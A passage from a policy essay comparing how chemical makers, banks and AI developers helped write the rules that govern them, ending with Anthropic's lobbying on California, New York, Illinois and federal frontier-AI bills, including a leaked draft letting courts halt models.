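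As with drugs, expiring fees gave Congress an occasion to reopen the law. The 2016 Act let the EPA charge chemical companies until 30 September 2026, and Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate EPW Committee Examines Draft TSCA Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act* (2026) puts the fees at roughly a quarter of the budget for reviewing new chemicals. The 2007 drug-fee renewal strengthened safety monitoring after the Vioxx scandal, but the 2026 chemical drafts followed no comparable scandal, and their main proposals would ease the reviews of new chemicals. The Senate draft would extend the fees for 20 years, giving both the industry and its critics fewer chances to reopen the law.

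### Responsible Care

Chemical makers have also written rules for themselves. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of Americans viewed the chemical industry favourably, down from 30% in 1980. The trade association that later became the American Chemistry Council responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, including plans for emergencies and reducing waste, but did not specify how much waste a company should cut. Members assessed their own progress, and the association never expelled a company for falling short.

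In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), two business scholars tested the programme using the toxic emissions that factories must report to the EPA. Their data covered 3,606 facilities of about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each plant by comparing it with similar ones:

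relative emissions = *E* − *E\**

Here *E* is the plant's weighted emissions, and *E\** is the amount predicted from its size and branch of the industry. A positive score means a plant pollutes more than its peers.

Members had higher scores than non-members at the start and improved more slowly afterwards. Some unmeasured difference could explain this, so King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself over time. The effect of membership was then no longer statistically significant. But that test relied only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, and it might easily have missed a real effect. King and Lenox were more confident that the programme had not sped up members' progress than that it had slowed it. Weighted emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the decade.

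In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the Council replied that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a United Nations summit in Johannesburg had recognised the programme. Neither point rebuts the emissions figures for the 1990s.

Comparisons of members with non-members are complicated because firms decide whether to join. If companies that struggle to cut pollution join in order to learn from others, membership will look harmful even when it helps. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by using factors that affect a firm's decision to join but not pollution at the plant under study. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey may persuade Dow to join, which brings its Louisiana plant into the programme without giving that plant any other reason to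 change.

They applied this method to 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase equals more than three years of that decline. King and Lenox had suggested that membership might do this by making careful and careless firms look alike, which eases the outside pressure on the careless ones.

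The method assumes that plants of the same firm do not share improvements in pollution control. If they do, pressure in New Jersey could also reduce pollution at the firm's plants in Louisiana. The single figure also makes the size of the effect look more certain than it is. An earlier draft of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used fewer plants and found a rise in pollution per employee in only some versions of the analysis. Neither the draft nor the published article found that membership reduced pollution on average.

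For accidents, by contrast, the same two economists estimated in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) that membership prevented 2.99 a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. A second method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66. Members may have followed the codes where doing so protected them. An explosion is visible at once and can wreck the company's own plant, whereas toxic emissions cause harm slowly and mostly to other people.

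The Council announced in 2002 that members would need certification from independent auditors. The scheme started in 2005, and every member had to complete an audit by the end of 2007. The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*), but the scheme set no limit on emissions. The published version of that paper, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), compared members with non-members before and after the change, using 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect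 on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

Both studies could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the results suggest that outside auditors add little if they check only a company's procedures, and the same applies to third-party evaluators of AI. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's self-regulation, which was backed by a government regulator. The nuclear operators' own body twice gave its assessments to that regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

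### How the four predictions fare

The rules again covered slow, hard-to-trace harm worst. The 1976 Act required proof of such harm from the agency that had the least data. Responsible Care offers an even closer test, because the same companies under the same programme had fewer accidents but polluted no less. However, the estimates are sensitive to the choice of method, which makes the comparison less firm.

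The 1976 Act almost entirely exempted what chemical makers were already doing. It left 62,000 existing products alone and required notice only of new ones. By 2016 the makers had accepted a federal review of those existing products, after state laws had made the alternative worse. Similarly, the developer in the hypothetical coalition accepted a power to halt its model only when it faced a harsher law.

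The prediction about outsiders fits this case less well. Environmental groups took part in the 2016 negotiations and won their main demand, that decisions about a chemical's risk ignore cost. Senators also defended some of the people who stood to lose, which is why older state restrictions survived. People whom a future state law might have protected had no equally effective advocates, and they lost the most under the Act.

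Chemical makers have both fought and accepted rules that stop a product. Until 2016 the EPA could ban a chemical only after showing that milder measures would fail, and the industry used that requirement to defeat the asbestos ban. But the Council later supported the 2016 law that removed it, and makers of ozone-destroying gases had already accepted a phase-out under the Montreal Protocol. In 2016 producers fought harder over who could impose a ban than over whether anyone could. They accepted a stronger EPA in return for a provision under which a single favourable EPA finding can protect a chemical's use from new restrictions in all fifty states.

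## What happened when banks helped to write financial rules?

After 2016 the EPA was responsible for judging how risky a chemical was. Basel II, an international agreement on banking rules completed in 2004, let the largest banks judge how risky their own loans were. Financial rules also affect many companies outside banking, such as airlines that use contracts with banks to fix the price they pay for fuel. Like the toymakers that buy chemicals, these companies are in much the same position as AI deployers.

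### Banks that measure their own risk

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have put in, plus the profits they have left in, and excludes what it has borrowed from depositors and others. A bank that lends 100, using 92 of deposits and 8 of capital, can lose 8 and still repay its depositors. Shareholders often prefer less capital, because the same profit then gives them a higher return. If the loan makes a profit of 1 a year, the return is 12.5% on capital of 8 and 25% on capital of 4. Losses beyond the capital fall on depositors, other lenders or taxpayers.

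The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets the international minimum. In simplified form, the rule is

capital = 8% × risk weight × loan

Under the Committee's first agreement, in 1988, nearly every loan to a company had a weight of 100%. A loan of 100 therefore needed 8 of capital, however risky the borrower was. Basel II let large banks, with their supervisor's approval, use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. A formula turned that estimate into a weight, and an estimate low enough to give a weight of 50% halved the required capital to 4. There was a good case for this, since banks know their borrowers better than regulators do and a single weight made risky, high-interest loans more attractive. But a bank could also reduce its required capital by underestimating the risk of default.

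In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig used loan-by-loan records from Germany to compare banks' predictions with actual defaults. The default rates banks estimated for regulatory purposes were 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low. If a bank expected 10 borrowers in 1,000 to default, an error of that size means 15 to 20 did. Loans made under the new approach also carried higher interest rates, which suggests that the bankers who priced them knew they were riskier than the models showed.

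The financial crisis began soon after Germany adopted the rules and could explain some of the error. But *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, a related study of German loans, found no such error in banks' estimates when they did not affect a loan's capital requirement, although a crisis should have upset those estimates too.

The rules also changed which banks did the lending. In a 2014 version of their paper, Behn and colleagues report that large banks' capital requirements fell and these banks expanded at the expense of smaller banks, which had not adopted the models. A rule can thus give large firms an advantage over small ones by lowering the large firms' costs, even if it doesn't raise costs for the small firms.

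While the Committee was still drafting the rules, *An Academic Response to Basel II* (Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues, 2001) raised another problem, arguing that the proposals ignored the risk banks create by acting alike. Suppose ten banks hold the same bonds and use models that require them to sell when prices become volatile. One bank could sell without much effect, but if all ten sell at once, the price drops, measured risk rises and they have to sell again. Together they cause a crash, even though each is following a prudent rule. A later paper, *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, describes the belief that safe banks add up to a safe system as a fallacy of composition. No bank had much reason to raise this in the consultation, because the danger would not have appeared in its own figures.

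### How much influence did banks have in Basel?

Many scholars have called Basel II a case of regulatory capture. *Transnational Regulatory Capture?* (Young 2012) examined that claim and found that banks had very good access to the Basel Committee, but that accounts of their influence were often overstated. For example, *Leveraged Interests* (Pagliari and Young 2014) reports that German banks complained from 1999 that the new rules would hurt lending to small and medium-sized firms, but Germany's regulators refused to seek special treatment for one class of borrower.

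The banks made progress only after associations of manufacturers, craftsmen and merchants joined them. The associations lobbied members of parliament, who passed an all-party resolution, and Chancellor Gerhard Schröder threatened to block the agreement in Europe. In July 2002 the Committee let banks hold less capital against loans to small firms.

American banks, by contrast, met opposition when they asked the Committee to drop a safeguard on home mortgages. The Federal Reserve had begun to look into their arguments. Mortgage insurers, which bear losses when borrowers default, then produced more detailed data covering a longer period and argued that the rules were already too lenient. The Federal Reserve kept the safeguard. The insurers probably had a commercial motive too, since a bank that must hold more capital against risky mortgages has more reason to insure them.

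Pagliari and Young chose these cases to illustrate their argument. Neither case concerns the decision to let banks use their own models, which suited the largest banks very well. But the cases do show that banks could lose on specific points, especially when another industry had an interest in contradicting them and the data to do it.

### The investment banks' voluntary supervisor

In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created a voluntary programme to supervise large investment banks as whole groups, which no American regulator was doing. According to SEC Actions' *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC's Requests For Additional Authority*, the programme allowed the banks' European operations to avoid oversight by the European Union. Banks that joined could also use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed.

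Bear Stearns, one of the programme's members, collapsed in March 2008. *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), published that September by the SEC's Office of Inspector General, found that the firm had met the programme's capital requirements when it failed. SEC staff had seen warning signs, including heavy borrowing and a concentration in mortgage securities, but had not made the firm reduce these risks. They had also let the banks' internal auditors do work that the rules assigned to outside auditors. Staff had asked Bear Stearns whether it was considering raising capital but did not press it to do so, and the programme gave them no power to compel it.

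More capital might not have saved the firm, because it failed when lenders stopped renewing its short-term loans. It is harder to dispute that the supervision was weak. According to American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report*, the SEC closed the programme the day after the report, and its chairman, Christopher Cox, said that "voluntary regulation does not work". European supervision had been a real alternative for the banks, but it led them to join an American programme that they were free to leave.

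### Ratings paid for by the seller

Banks and investors also relied on credit ratings, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors used to pay for ratings, but since the early 1970s the issuer, the company or bank selling the bond, has usually paid. An issuer wants a high grade and can take its business to another agency, so an agency that grades strictly may lose customers. Basel II made ratings more important by letting banks without their own models use them to set risk weights.

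In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), John Griffin and Dragon Tang studied 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debt that banks sell in slices. They found that a leading rating agency often gave its top grade, AAA, to a larger slice than its main model supported. Before April 2007, 91.2% of AAA-rated deals met only the agency's own default standard for AA, a lower grade.

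That study does not prove that the fees were to blame, since the agency may have misjudged a new product. Better evidence on fees comes from 1974, when Standard & Poor's began charging bond issuers for ratings, as its competitor Moody's already did. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie found that Standard & Poor's had rated the same bonds lower than Moody's when investors paid for its ratings, and that the difference disappeared once issuers paid. AI developers create the same conflict of interest when they choose and pay their own evaluators. An experiment with pollution auditors in India has tested a remedy.

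### Airlines and farmers against speculators

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else. Suppose an airline will need 10 million gallons of fuel in six months and signs a contract that fixes the price at $2 a gallon. If fuel rises to $2.50, the contract pays the airline $5 million, which covers the increase in its fuel bill. This is *hedging*. A *speculator* signs the same kind of contract without needing any fuel, hoping to profit. Hedgers usually need speculators to take the other side of the contract, but many people blamed speculators when oil reached $147 a barrel in July 2008 and then fell to $33 by December.

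A coalition of airlines, truckers, fuel dealers, farm groups, and consumer and environmental organisations wrote to Congress twice the following summer. The letters, collected in Commodity Markets Oversight Coalition's *A Call for Meaningful Reform of Commodities Trading* (2009), asked for *position limits* across all markets at once. These limits cap how much of a commodity one trader may control through derivatives. The existing levels for energy were weak. In one year, 70 traders had exceeded the New York Mercantile Exchange's levels, and nobody had disciplined them.

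The coalition wanted to limit hedging exemptions to "bona-fide commercial participants," a group that would include its own business members but not banks or index funds. It suggested that investors worried about inflation could buy precious metals or foreign currencies instead.

This is an exemption for members, but there is a good reason for it. A hedge offsets a risk that the airline already faces, so a cap on hedging could leave the airline more exposed without doing much to curb speculation. It was harder to decide how far such exemptions should go. In its August letter, the coalition admitted that its members might disagree over customised contracts that some businesses used, and asked Congress to accommodate them without opening new loopholes for speculators.

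The Commodity Markets Oversight Coalition continued to press for strict rules after Congress had acted. Its *Input on Commodity Futures Trading Commission Reauthorization* (2013) asked for a cap on speculators as a group, larger fines, and ten years instead of five for regulators to bring cases. The fines and the longer period would also have applied to any member that broke the law. But the letter also supported a bill to exempt commercial users from putting up cash as security for their contracts, provided the exemption stayed narrow.

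### The exception for companies that hedge

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, the main American response to the financial crisis, placed most privately traded derivatives under federal regulation. It required dealers to send standard contracts through a clearinghouse, which stands between the two parties and collects security, called *margin*, in case one cannot pay. The need for this had become clear in 2008, when the insurer AIG could not meet its obligations on derivatives and the government rescued it.

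Companies that hedged disliked paying margin. If fuel fell to $1.50, the airline in the example would lose $5 million on its contract and save the same amount on fuel. But a clearinghouse would demand the $5 million at once, while the airline would save only as it bought the fuel.

The US Chamber of Commerce organised these companies into the Coalition for Derivatives End-Users, whose members included Ford, Boeing and Apple. The coalition wrote to every member of Congress asking for an exemption, according to Pagliari and Young. Americans for Financial Reform, an alliance of consumer, labour and small-business groups, replied that an exemption could create loopholes "large enough to fly a jet aircraft through". It also argued that the crisis had cost the companies far more than the new rules would.

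Banks had a poor reputation after the crisis and began to argue on their customers' behalf. A trade association of derivatives dealers estimated that the legislation could cost US companies up to $1 trillion. Barney Frank, who led the bill through the House, accused the banks of using their customers as hostages. Congress exempted non-financial companies that used derivatives to hedge, but not contracts between financial firms.

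The banks nevertheless gained from the companies' campaign, because the companies also opposed measures aimed only at banks. One proposal would have let investors buy insurance against a borrower's default only if they had lent that borrower money. Frank said he had not cared whether the financial industry liked it, but had listened to businesses that used derivatives to produce goods and services. Congress weakened or abandoned several proposals of this kind. On commodities, by contrast, farm and fuel groups opposed the banks, and Congress required limits on the size of the positions traders could hold.

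Alliances like these are possible in finance because so many other businesses depend on it. Pagliari and Young classified 20,235 responses to 562 government consultations in several industries. In finance, 48% of the business responses came from firms that the proposed rule did not target, compared with 16% in agriculture and telecommunications. The companies' objections to margin were probably sincere, since it would have tied up their cash. They could help the banks without sharing their aims, and a hospital that feared higher prices for AI software could help a developer in the same way.

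### Narrowing the law through its details

Congress left many definitions to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a small agency that had never regulated these private markets. *The Second Half* (Pagliari, 2018) examines how the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission wrote those definitions. More than half of the 1,160 firms and associations Pagliari classified came from outside finance, but financial groups accounted for about three-quarters of the recorded meetings with the two agencies.

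One dispute was over which firms counted as "swap dealers" and so had to follow the strictest rules. (A swap is a common kind of privately traded derivative.) The CFTC first proposed to include any firm that dealt in more than $100 million of swaps a year. Energy companies objected that a single shipment of crude oil could exceed that, and BP and Shell suggested $3.5 billion. The CFTC's chairman, Gary Gensler, recalled the energy trader Enron, which had failed in 2001, and warned against creating a "BP loophole". After a House committee approved a bill to exempt companies that hedged, the CFTC chose $8 billion, more than twice what BP and Shell had suggested.

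Gensler had expected more than 200 firms to register, but only 104 had registered as dealers by March 2017. The big banks and Americans for Financial Reform had both opposed the narrower definition, which spared the banks' potential competitors. Consumer advocates blamed the financial industry for the result, although energy companies had done much of the lobbying.

The banks and their customers were allies again on trading rules. The CFTC wanted customers on certain electronic platforms to request prices from at least five firms, so that dealers would have to compete. Banks, asset managers and the Coalition for Derivatives End-Users opposed this. Some argued that a customer that reveals its plans to many dealers may get a worse price. The CFTC reduced the minimum to two firms at first and three later.

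The CFTC kept to its proposed rules where the industry was divided. Large dealers wanted to restrict clearinghouse membership to firms with at least $300 million or even $1 billion in capital. Hedge funds and smaller brokers wanted it open to more firms, and the CFTC kept its proposed threshold of $50 million. Pagliari concludes that regulators could defend a strict rule more easily when affected businesses disagreed with one another. But he studied only a few rules in detail, and Congress intervened more often on the rules that the CFTC relaxed.

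A bank did write some later changes. Dodd-Frank had required banks to move certain derivatives trading into separate companies without access to federal deposit insurance. In December 2014 Congress repealed most of that requirement in a clause of a $1.1 trillion spending bill. Citigroup had drafted more than 70 of the 85 lines in the legislation on which the clause was based.

### Ten years to set position limits

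The CFTC issued its first rule on position limits under Dodd-Frank in 2011, after receiving more than 15,000 comment letters. Most supported the proposal, and only about 55 commenters asked the CFTC to withdraw it or make major changes. The airlines' trade association thought the limits were too loose to prevent another price spike, according to eTurboNews' *Air Transport Association pleads for reduced fuel speculation*. The derivatives industry sued, and in September 2012 a federal judge struck down most of the rule. The judge held that the CFTC had not resolved an ambiguity in the law about when it could impose limits.

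Three more proposals followed in 2013 and 2016, but none became final. The agency approved a new rule by three votes to two on 15 October 2020, according to Ropes & Gray's *CFTC Finalizes Revised Rules on Position Limits for Futures and Swaps* (2020). The table compares the coalition's requests with the rule's contents, taken mainly from CFTC's *Position Limits for Derivatives*.

| What the coalition had asked for | What the 2020 rule did |
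|---|---|
| Keep exemptions for commercial hedging | Kept and widened them |
| Deny hedging exemptions to financial traders | Mostly did so, except where a trader offsets a contract with a genuine hedger |
| Limit speculation in energy as well as farm goods | Added oil, gas and fuel, but with federal limits only in the period around delivery |
| Restrict index funds | Left contracts based on commodity indexes outside the limits |
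| Cap speculators as a group | Set no such cap |

The rule's list of hedging exemptions grew from six to 11, according to Katten's *CFTC Adopts New Rules on Position Limits for Derivatives*. The limits around delivery could be as high as 25% of the deliverable supply, and Fuel Oil News' *Commodity End-Users Applaud CFTC Action on Speculation Limits* notes that the coalition had questioned in 2011 whether that level would be effective.

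Businesses that hedged had reason to be pleased with the CFTC's final rule on speculative position limits. *Opening Statement of Chairman Heath P. Tarbert in Support of Final Rule* (Tarbert, 2020) says the CFTC was "removing a cloud" from markets that Americans needed for hedging. Grainnet's *NGFA Commends CFTC for Approving Final Rule on Speculative Position Limits* reports that a grain traders' association praised the new exemptions and higher limits. The limit near delivery for corn, wheat and soybeans doubled from 600 contracts to 1,200.

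Public-interest groups that had signed the 2009 letters were much less satisfied. Speaking for Public Citizen in *Flawed CFTC Proposal on Position Limits Should be Withdrawn*, Slocum called the proposed exemptions "overly generous" and objected to the authority given to profit-making exchanges. The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy (IATP) quoted Commissioner Dan Berkovitz, who said in his dissent that under the rule "the players on the field are the referees". It also criticised the lack of limits on index funds.

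Most of the public attention had gone by the time of the 2020 proposal, and the CFTC received about 75 relevant letters on it. The CFTC's *Position Limits for Derivatives* (2021) lists fuel dealers, farm cooperatives and many cotton merchants among the commenters, but no airline association.

The businesses in the coalition thus got more of the exemptions they wanted for themselves than of the limits they wanted on others. This does not show that they traded the limits for the exemptions, since they asked for tighter limits for years and the derivatives industry was the one that went to court. The CFTC's majority in 2020 also wanted flexible rules, and economists still disagree about how much speculators affect commodity prices. If the effect is small, the weak limits harmed the public less than the coalition believed.

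### The predictions and the financial record

The idea that coalitions protect their members' conduct fits the users of derivatives better than any earlier case. The airlines and farm groups wanted strict limits with an exemption for hedging, and the manufacturers wanted an exemption from clearing. Both had reasonable arguments, which probably made their exemptions easier to obtain and keep. Basel II went further by letting large banks supply the estimates that determined how strictly the rules applied to them.

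Financial rules also dealt poorly with dangers that are slow to appear or hard to trace. It takes years of defaults to show that a bank's risk estimates are too low, and the risk created by many banks acting alike can't be traced to any one of them. But the Basel Committee responded to the first problem after the crisis, agreeing in 2017 that a bank's models could put its total risk-weighted assets no more than 27.5% below the standard calculation.

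People outside the negotiations fared unevenly. Groups representing taxpayers failed to stop the exception for companies that hedge, even though taxpayers may have to rescue a bank whose customers cannot pay. Drivers and shoppers were better represented, because the commodity coalition included consumer groups and its business members also wanted stable prices. Even so, the coalition's requests on index funds and total speculation, which would have helped those consumers most, failed.

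The expected resistance to rules that stop a product came mainly from the banks, which fought proposals to close or separate parts of their derivatives business. Airlines and farm groups were willing to restrict trading as long as the restrictions applied to speculators. The manufacturers had no derivatives business to lose, but they helped the banks keep theirs because they feared hedging would become more expensive.

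## What rules have AI developers helped to write?

In 2026, Anthropic gave a few congressional offices a 37-page draft law on the most advanced AI models, including its own. This is the best-documented case of a developer helping to write AI rules, because someone leaked the draft and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described his lobbying in unusual detail. Anthropic went further than Citigroup, which wrote most of the bill behind the 2014 clause that loosened the rules on banks' derivatives trading.

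Microsoft had done something similar on a smaller scale with Washington State's 2020 law on government use of facial recognition. The company had asked for such a law, and its sponsor, State Senator Joe Nguyen, worked there. Agencies must report how they plan to use the software, have trained staff review important decisions, and generally get a warrant before they track someone. Companies that sell the software must let outsiders test it for accuracy and bias. These safeguards are real, but most bind the agencies using the software, and the law does not cover use by private businesses. The state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union had wanted a moratorium, which would have closed a market to Microsoft. A few months later, Microsoft gave up part of that market by refusing to sell the software to American police until Congress regulated it.

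### Anthropic's changes to SB 1047

In February 2024, California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill (SB) 1047. It covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, follow it and be able to shut a model down. The bill would also have created a state agency to oversee developers and let the attorney general sue those that broke the rules, even if no one had yet been harmed.

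Anthropic proposed amendments that July in a letter quoted in *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*. It asked for "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", meaning that the state would hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes instead of deciding in advance how they should prevent them. In August Wiener removed the new agency from the bill, sharply limited fines before any harm had occurred, and said he had addressed Anthropic's main concerns. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

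Amodei gave his own account in a long post on 7 December 2026, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 translated in full in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He had concluded that the bill would almost certainly fail unless at least one large AI company was neutral towards it, and that all of them detested it. For several weeks he spent hours a day on the problem. He drafted alternative versions, wrote most of the letter and asked other companies what they could accept. Those companies decided that even the amended bill was too strict. He also read about regulatory capture, and came to think that it happens in some industries but that critics' use of the idea against AI regulation makes little sense.

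The amendments should be judged by the earlier test of whether a change weakens protection against the harm a company says it fears. Deterrence works badly for very large disasters because no company can pay for them. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and removes a 1-in-200 chance of a disaster that would cost the public $50 billion. The public gains $250 million on average. A developer that could pay at most $5 billion in damages saves only $25 million on average, so it has no financial reason to take the precaution. Anthropic was founded out of fear of such disasters, and it wanted to narrow the power best suited to dealing with them.

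The changes could also be defended, because in 2024 nobody agreed on what a good safety plan contained, and a new agency might have made poor practices legally binding. The amended bill still required a plan and still let the attorney general go to court over an imminent threat. Anthropic clearly influenced the text, which meets one part of Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, but it is debatable whether the public lost by it. The concessions did not bring about the result Amodei hoped for, since the other large companies kept opposing the bill and the governor vetoed it.

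### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

A year later Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Developers of the most advanced models must report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report safety concerns. Large developers must send California summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, which most AI laws don't cover.

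When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed. The former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed had suspected that large companies would want this. Endorsing a law that requires so little change is weak evidence of concern for the public. The law does add a fine for companies that abandon their published plans. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year.

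According to Amodei's post, Anthropic had prepared a stronger draft that contributed to the bill, and Wiener weakened the text so that at least one other large AI company would be neutral. An earlier version of SB 53 required yearly outside audits starting in 2030, but the final law does not. If Amodei is right, the least willing large company influenced the wording more than the most willing one did.

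In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it to largely match California's SB 53, which contains no such ban. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei counted the RAISE Act among the laws that Anthropic had helped to pass.

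*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills generally failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Company lobbying could explain this, but so could legislators' caution, since a duty that companies already meet is easy to write and opponents can't easily call it unworkable.

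### Illinois, Massachusetts and the split with OpenAI

Illinois went beyond existing practice with SB 315, which requires developers of the most advanced models to undergo independent audits. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the bill before the legislature passed it in May. Amodei says Anthropic played a key part, and calls the law the strongest on AI safety in the country. He also says SB 53 made it possible to press for stricter bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts.

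A proposal in the Massachusetts senate would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagreed with Google and OpenAI about it. Anthropic's position fits better with sincere concern, or with the fear of being undercut by less careful competitors, than with a wish to raise rivals' costs. An evaluation costs Google about as much as it costs Anthropic, and takes a smaller share of Google's revenue.

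OpenAI's record is more mixed. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and argued that the federal government, not the states, should regulate the most advanced AI. In June 2026 it published its own plan for federal rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a close reading of that plan, found that OpenAI had specified preemption of state law "far more fully" than the methods for measuring risk or the bodies that would assess it. A law written that way would override state rules immediately, before its own protections had been designed. But OpenAI did support the Illinois audits, so it does not oppose every costly state requirement.

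The companies' leaders have also taken different sides in elections. The political group Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. It wants one national set of AI rules, and it campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. The donation is better evidence of commitment than a letter of support, although it may also win Anthropic friends among the legislators who will regulate it.

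### A bipartisan bill and a leaked one

The federal draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 would have required large developers to undergo an outside audit every six months. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes this as a dramatic expansion of the Illinois idea. In return, states would have lost the power to regulate AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Penalties would have run up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act proposing federal preemption* (2026).

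*The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a section-by-section review on the forum LessWrong, called the Great American AI Act the best-drafted federal AI bill to date. The House Democratic Commission on AI, which Jeffries had set up to work with the industry, opposed the bill within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, judged it the best federal framework anyone had proposed for AI safety, but thought its preemption of state law was so broad that the bill would do more harm than good as written. The sponsors introduced a revised version in July as the FRONTIER Act.

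On 16 October Politico published the draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes an unfinished document, last edited on 29 September, with an empty findings section and blanks for the penalties. The document does not name Anthropic, but a spokesperson confirmed the draft.

The table compares the two federal texts with SB 53. Entries marked "June" come from the Obernolte–Trahan discussion draft and may differ in the July bill.

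| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom does it cover?** | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations to train, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Developers with over $500 million in revenue (June) | Developers of models that took over 10²⁵ operations, with a second tier above $500 million in revenue |
| **Which harms count?** | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | The same numbers (June) | The same numbers, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control |
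| **Who evaluates, and who pays?** | No outside evaluation required | Outside auditors who meet federal standards; developers must obtain the audits | Evaluators who register and certify themselves; developers may pay them |
| **Who can block a model?** | The law gives nobody this power | State legislatures and courts keep any power they have | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks, for 45 days at first |
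| **What does it preempt?** | Recent city and county rules on the same risks | State laws on advanced AI, including SB 53 (for three years, June) | State rules on safety disclosure, incident reports and evaluation, and state power to suspend a model |
| **Who can tighten it?** | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | Congress, and the states once preemption ends (June) | Congress only |

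The harm thresholds came from California, so their presence in the draft doesn't show that Anthropic weakened them. But they exclude a lot of harm. A model that helped to kill 40 people would fall below them, as would one that caused $900 million of damage in each of several separate incidents.

### Asking a court to halt a model

The critics' main complaint was that the draft did not let the Commerce Department halt a dangerous model itself. The journalist Shakeel Hashim set out their case in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026). The department would have to convince a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and the court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how a halt would hurt the developer, its users and the public.

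Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft included no instruction for the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. Because the draft also removed the power of state courts and legislatures to suspend a model, Calvin thought an order would probably be harder to get than under existing law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that no other agency or official could have suspended a model.

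Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, concluded that Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about the government's ability to enforce rules against everyone. The worry has some basis. Mowshowitz himself says in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that the government had already acted against one of the company's models, Fable 5, in a "terrible ad hoc fashion". He would prefer a formal power to halt a model first and argue about it afterwards, with a quick appeal to the courts.

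Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied in October that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the court procedure with those for urgent workplace or chemical dangers. Mowshowitz, who quotes the reply at length, objected that a workplace accident does limited damage, while a mistake with advanced AI may be impossible to undo.

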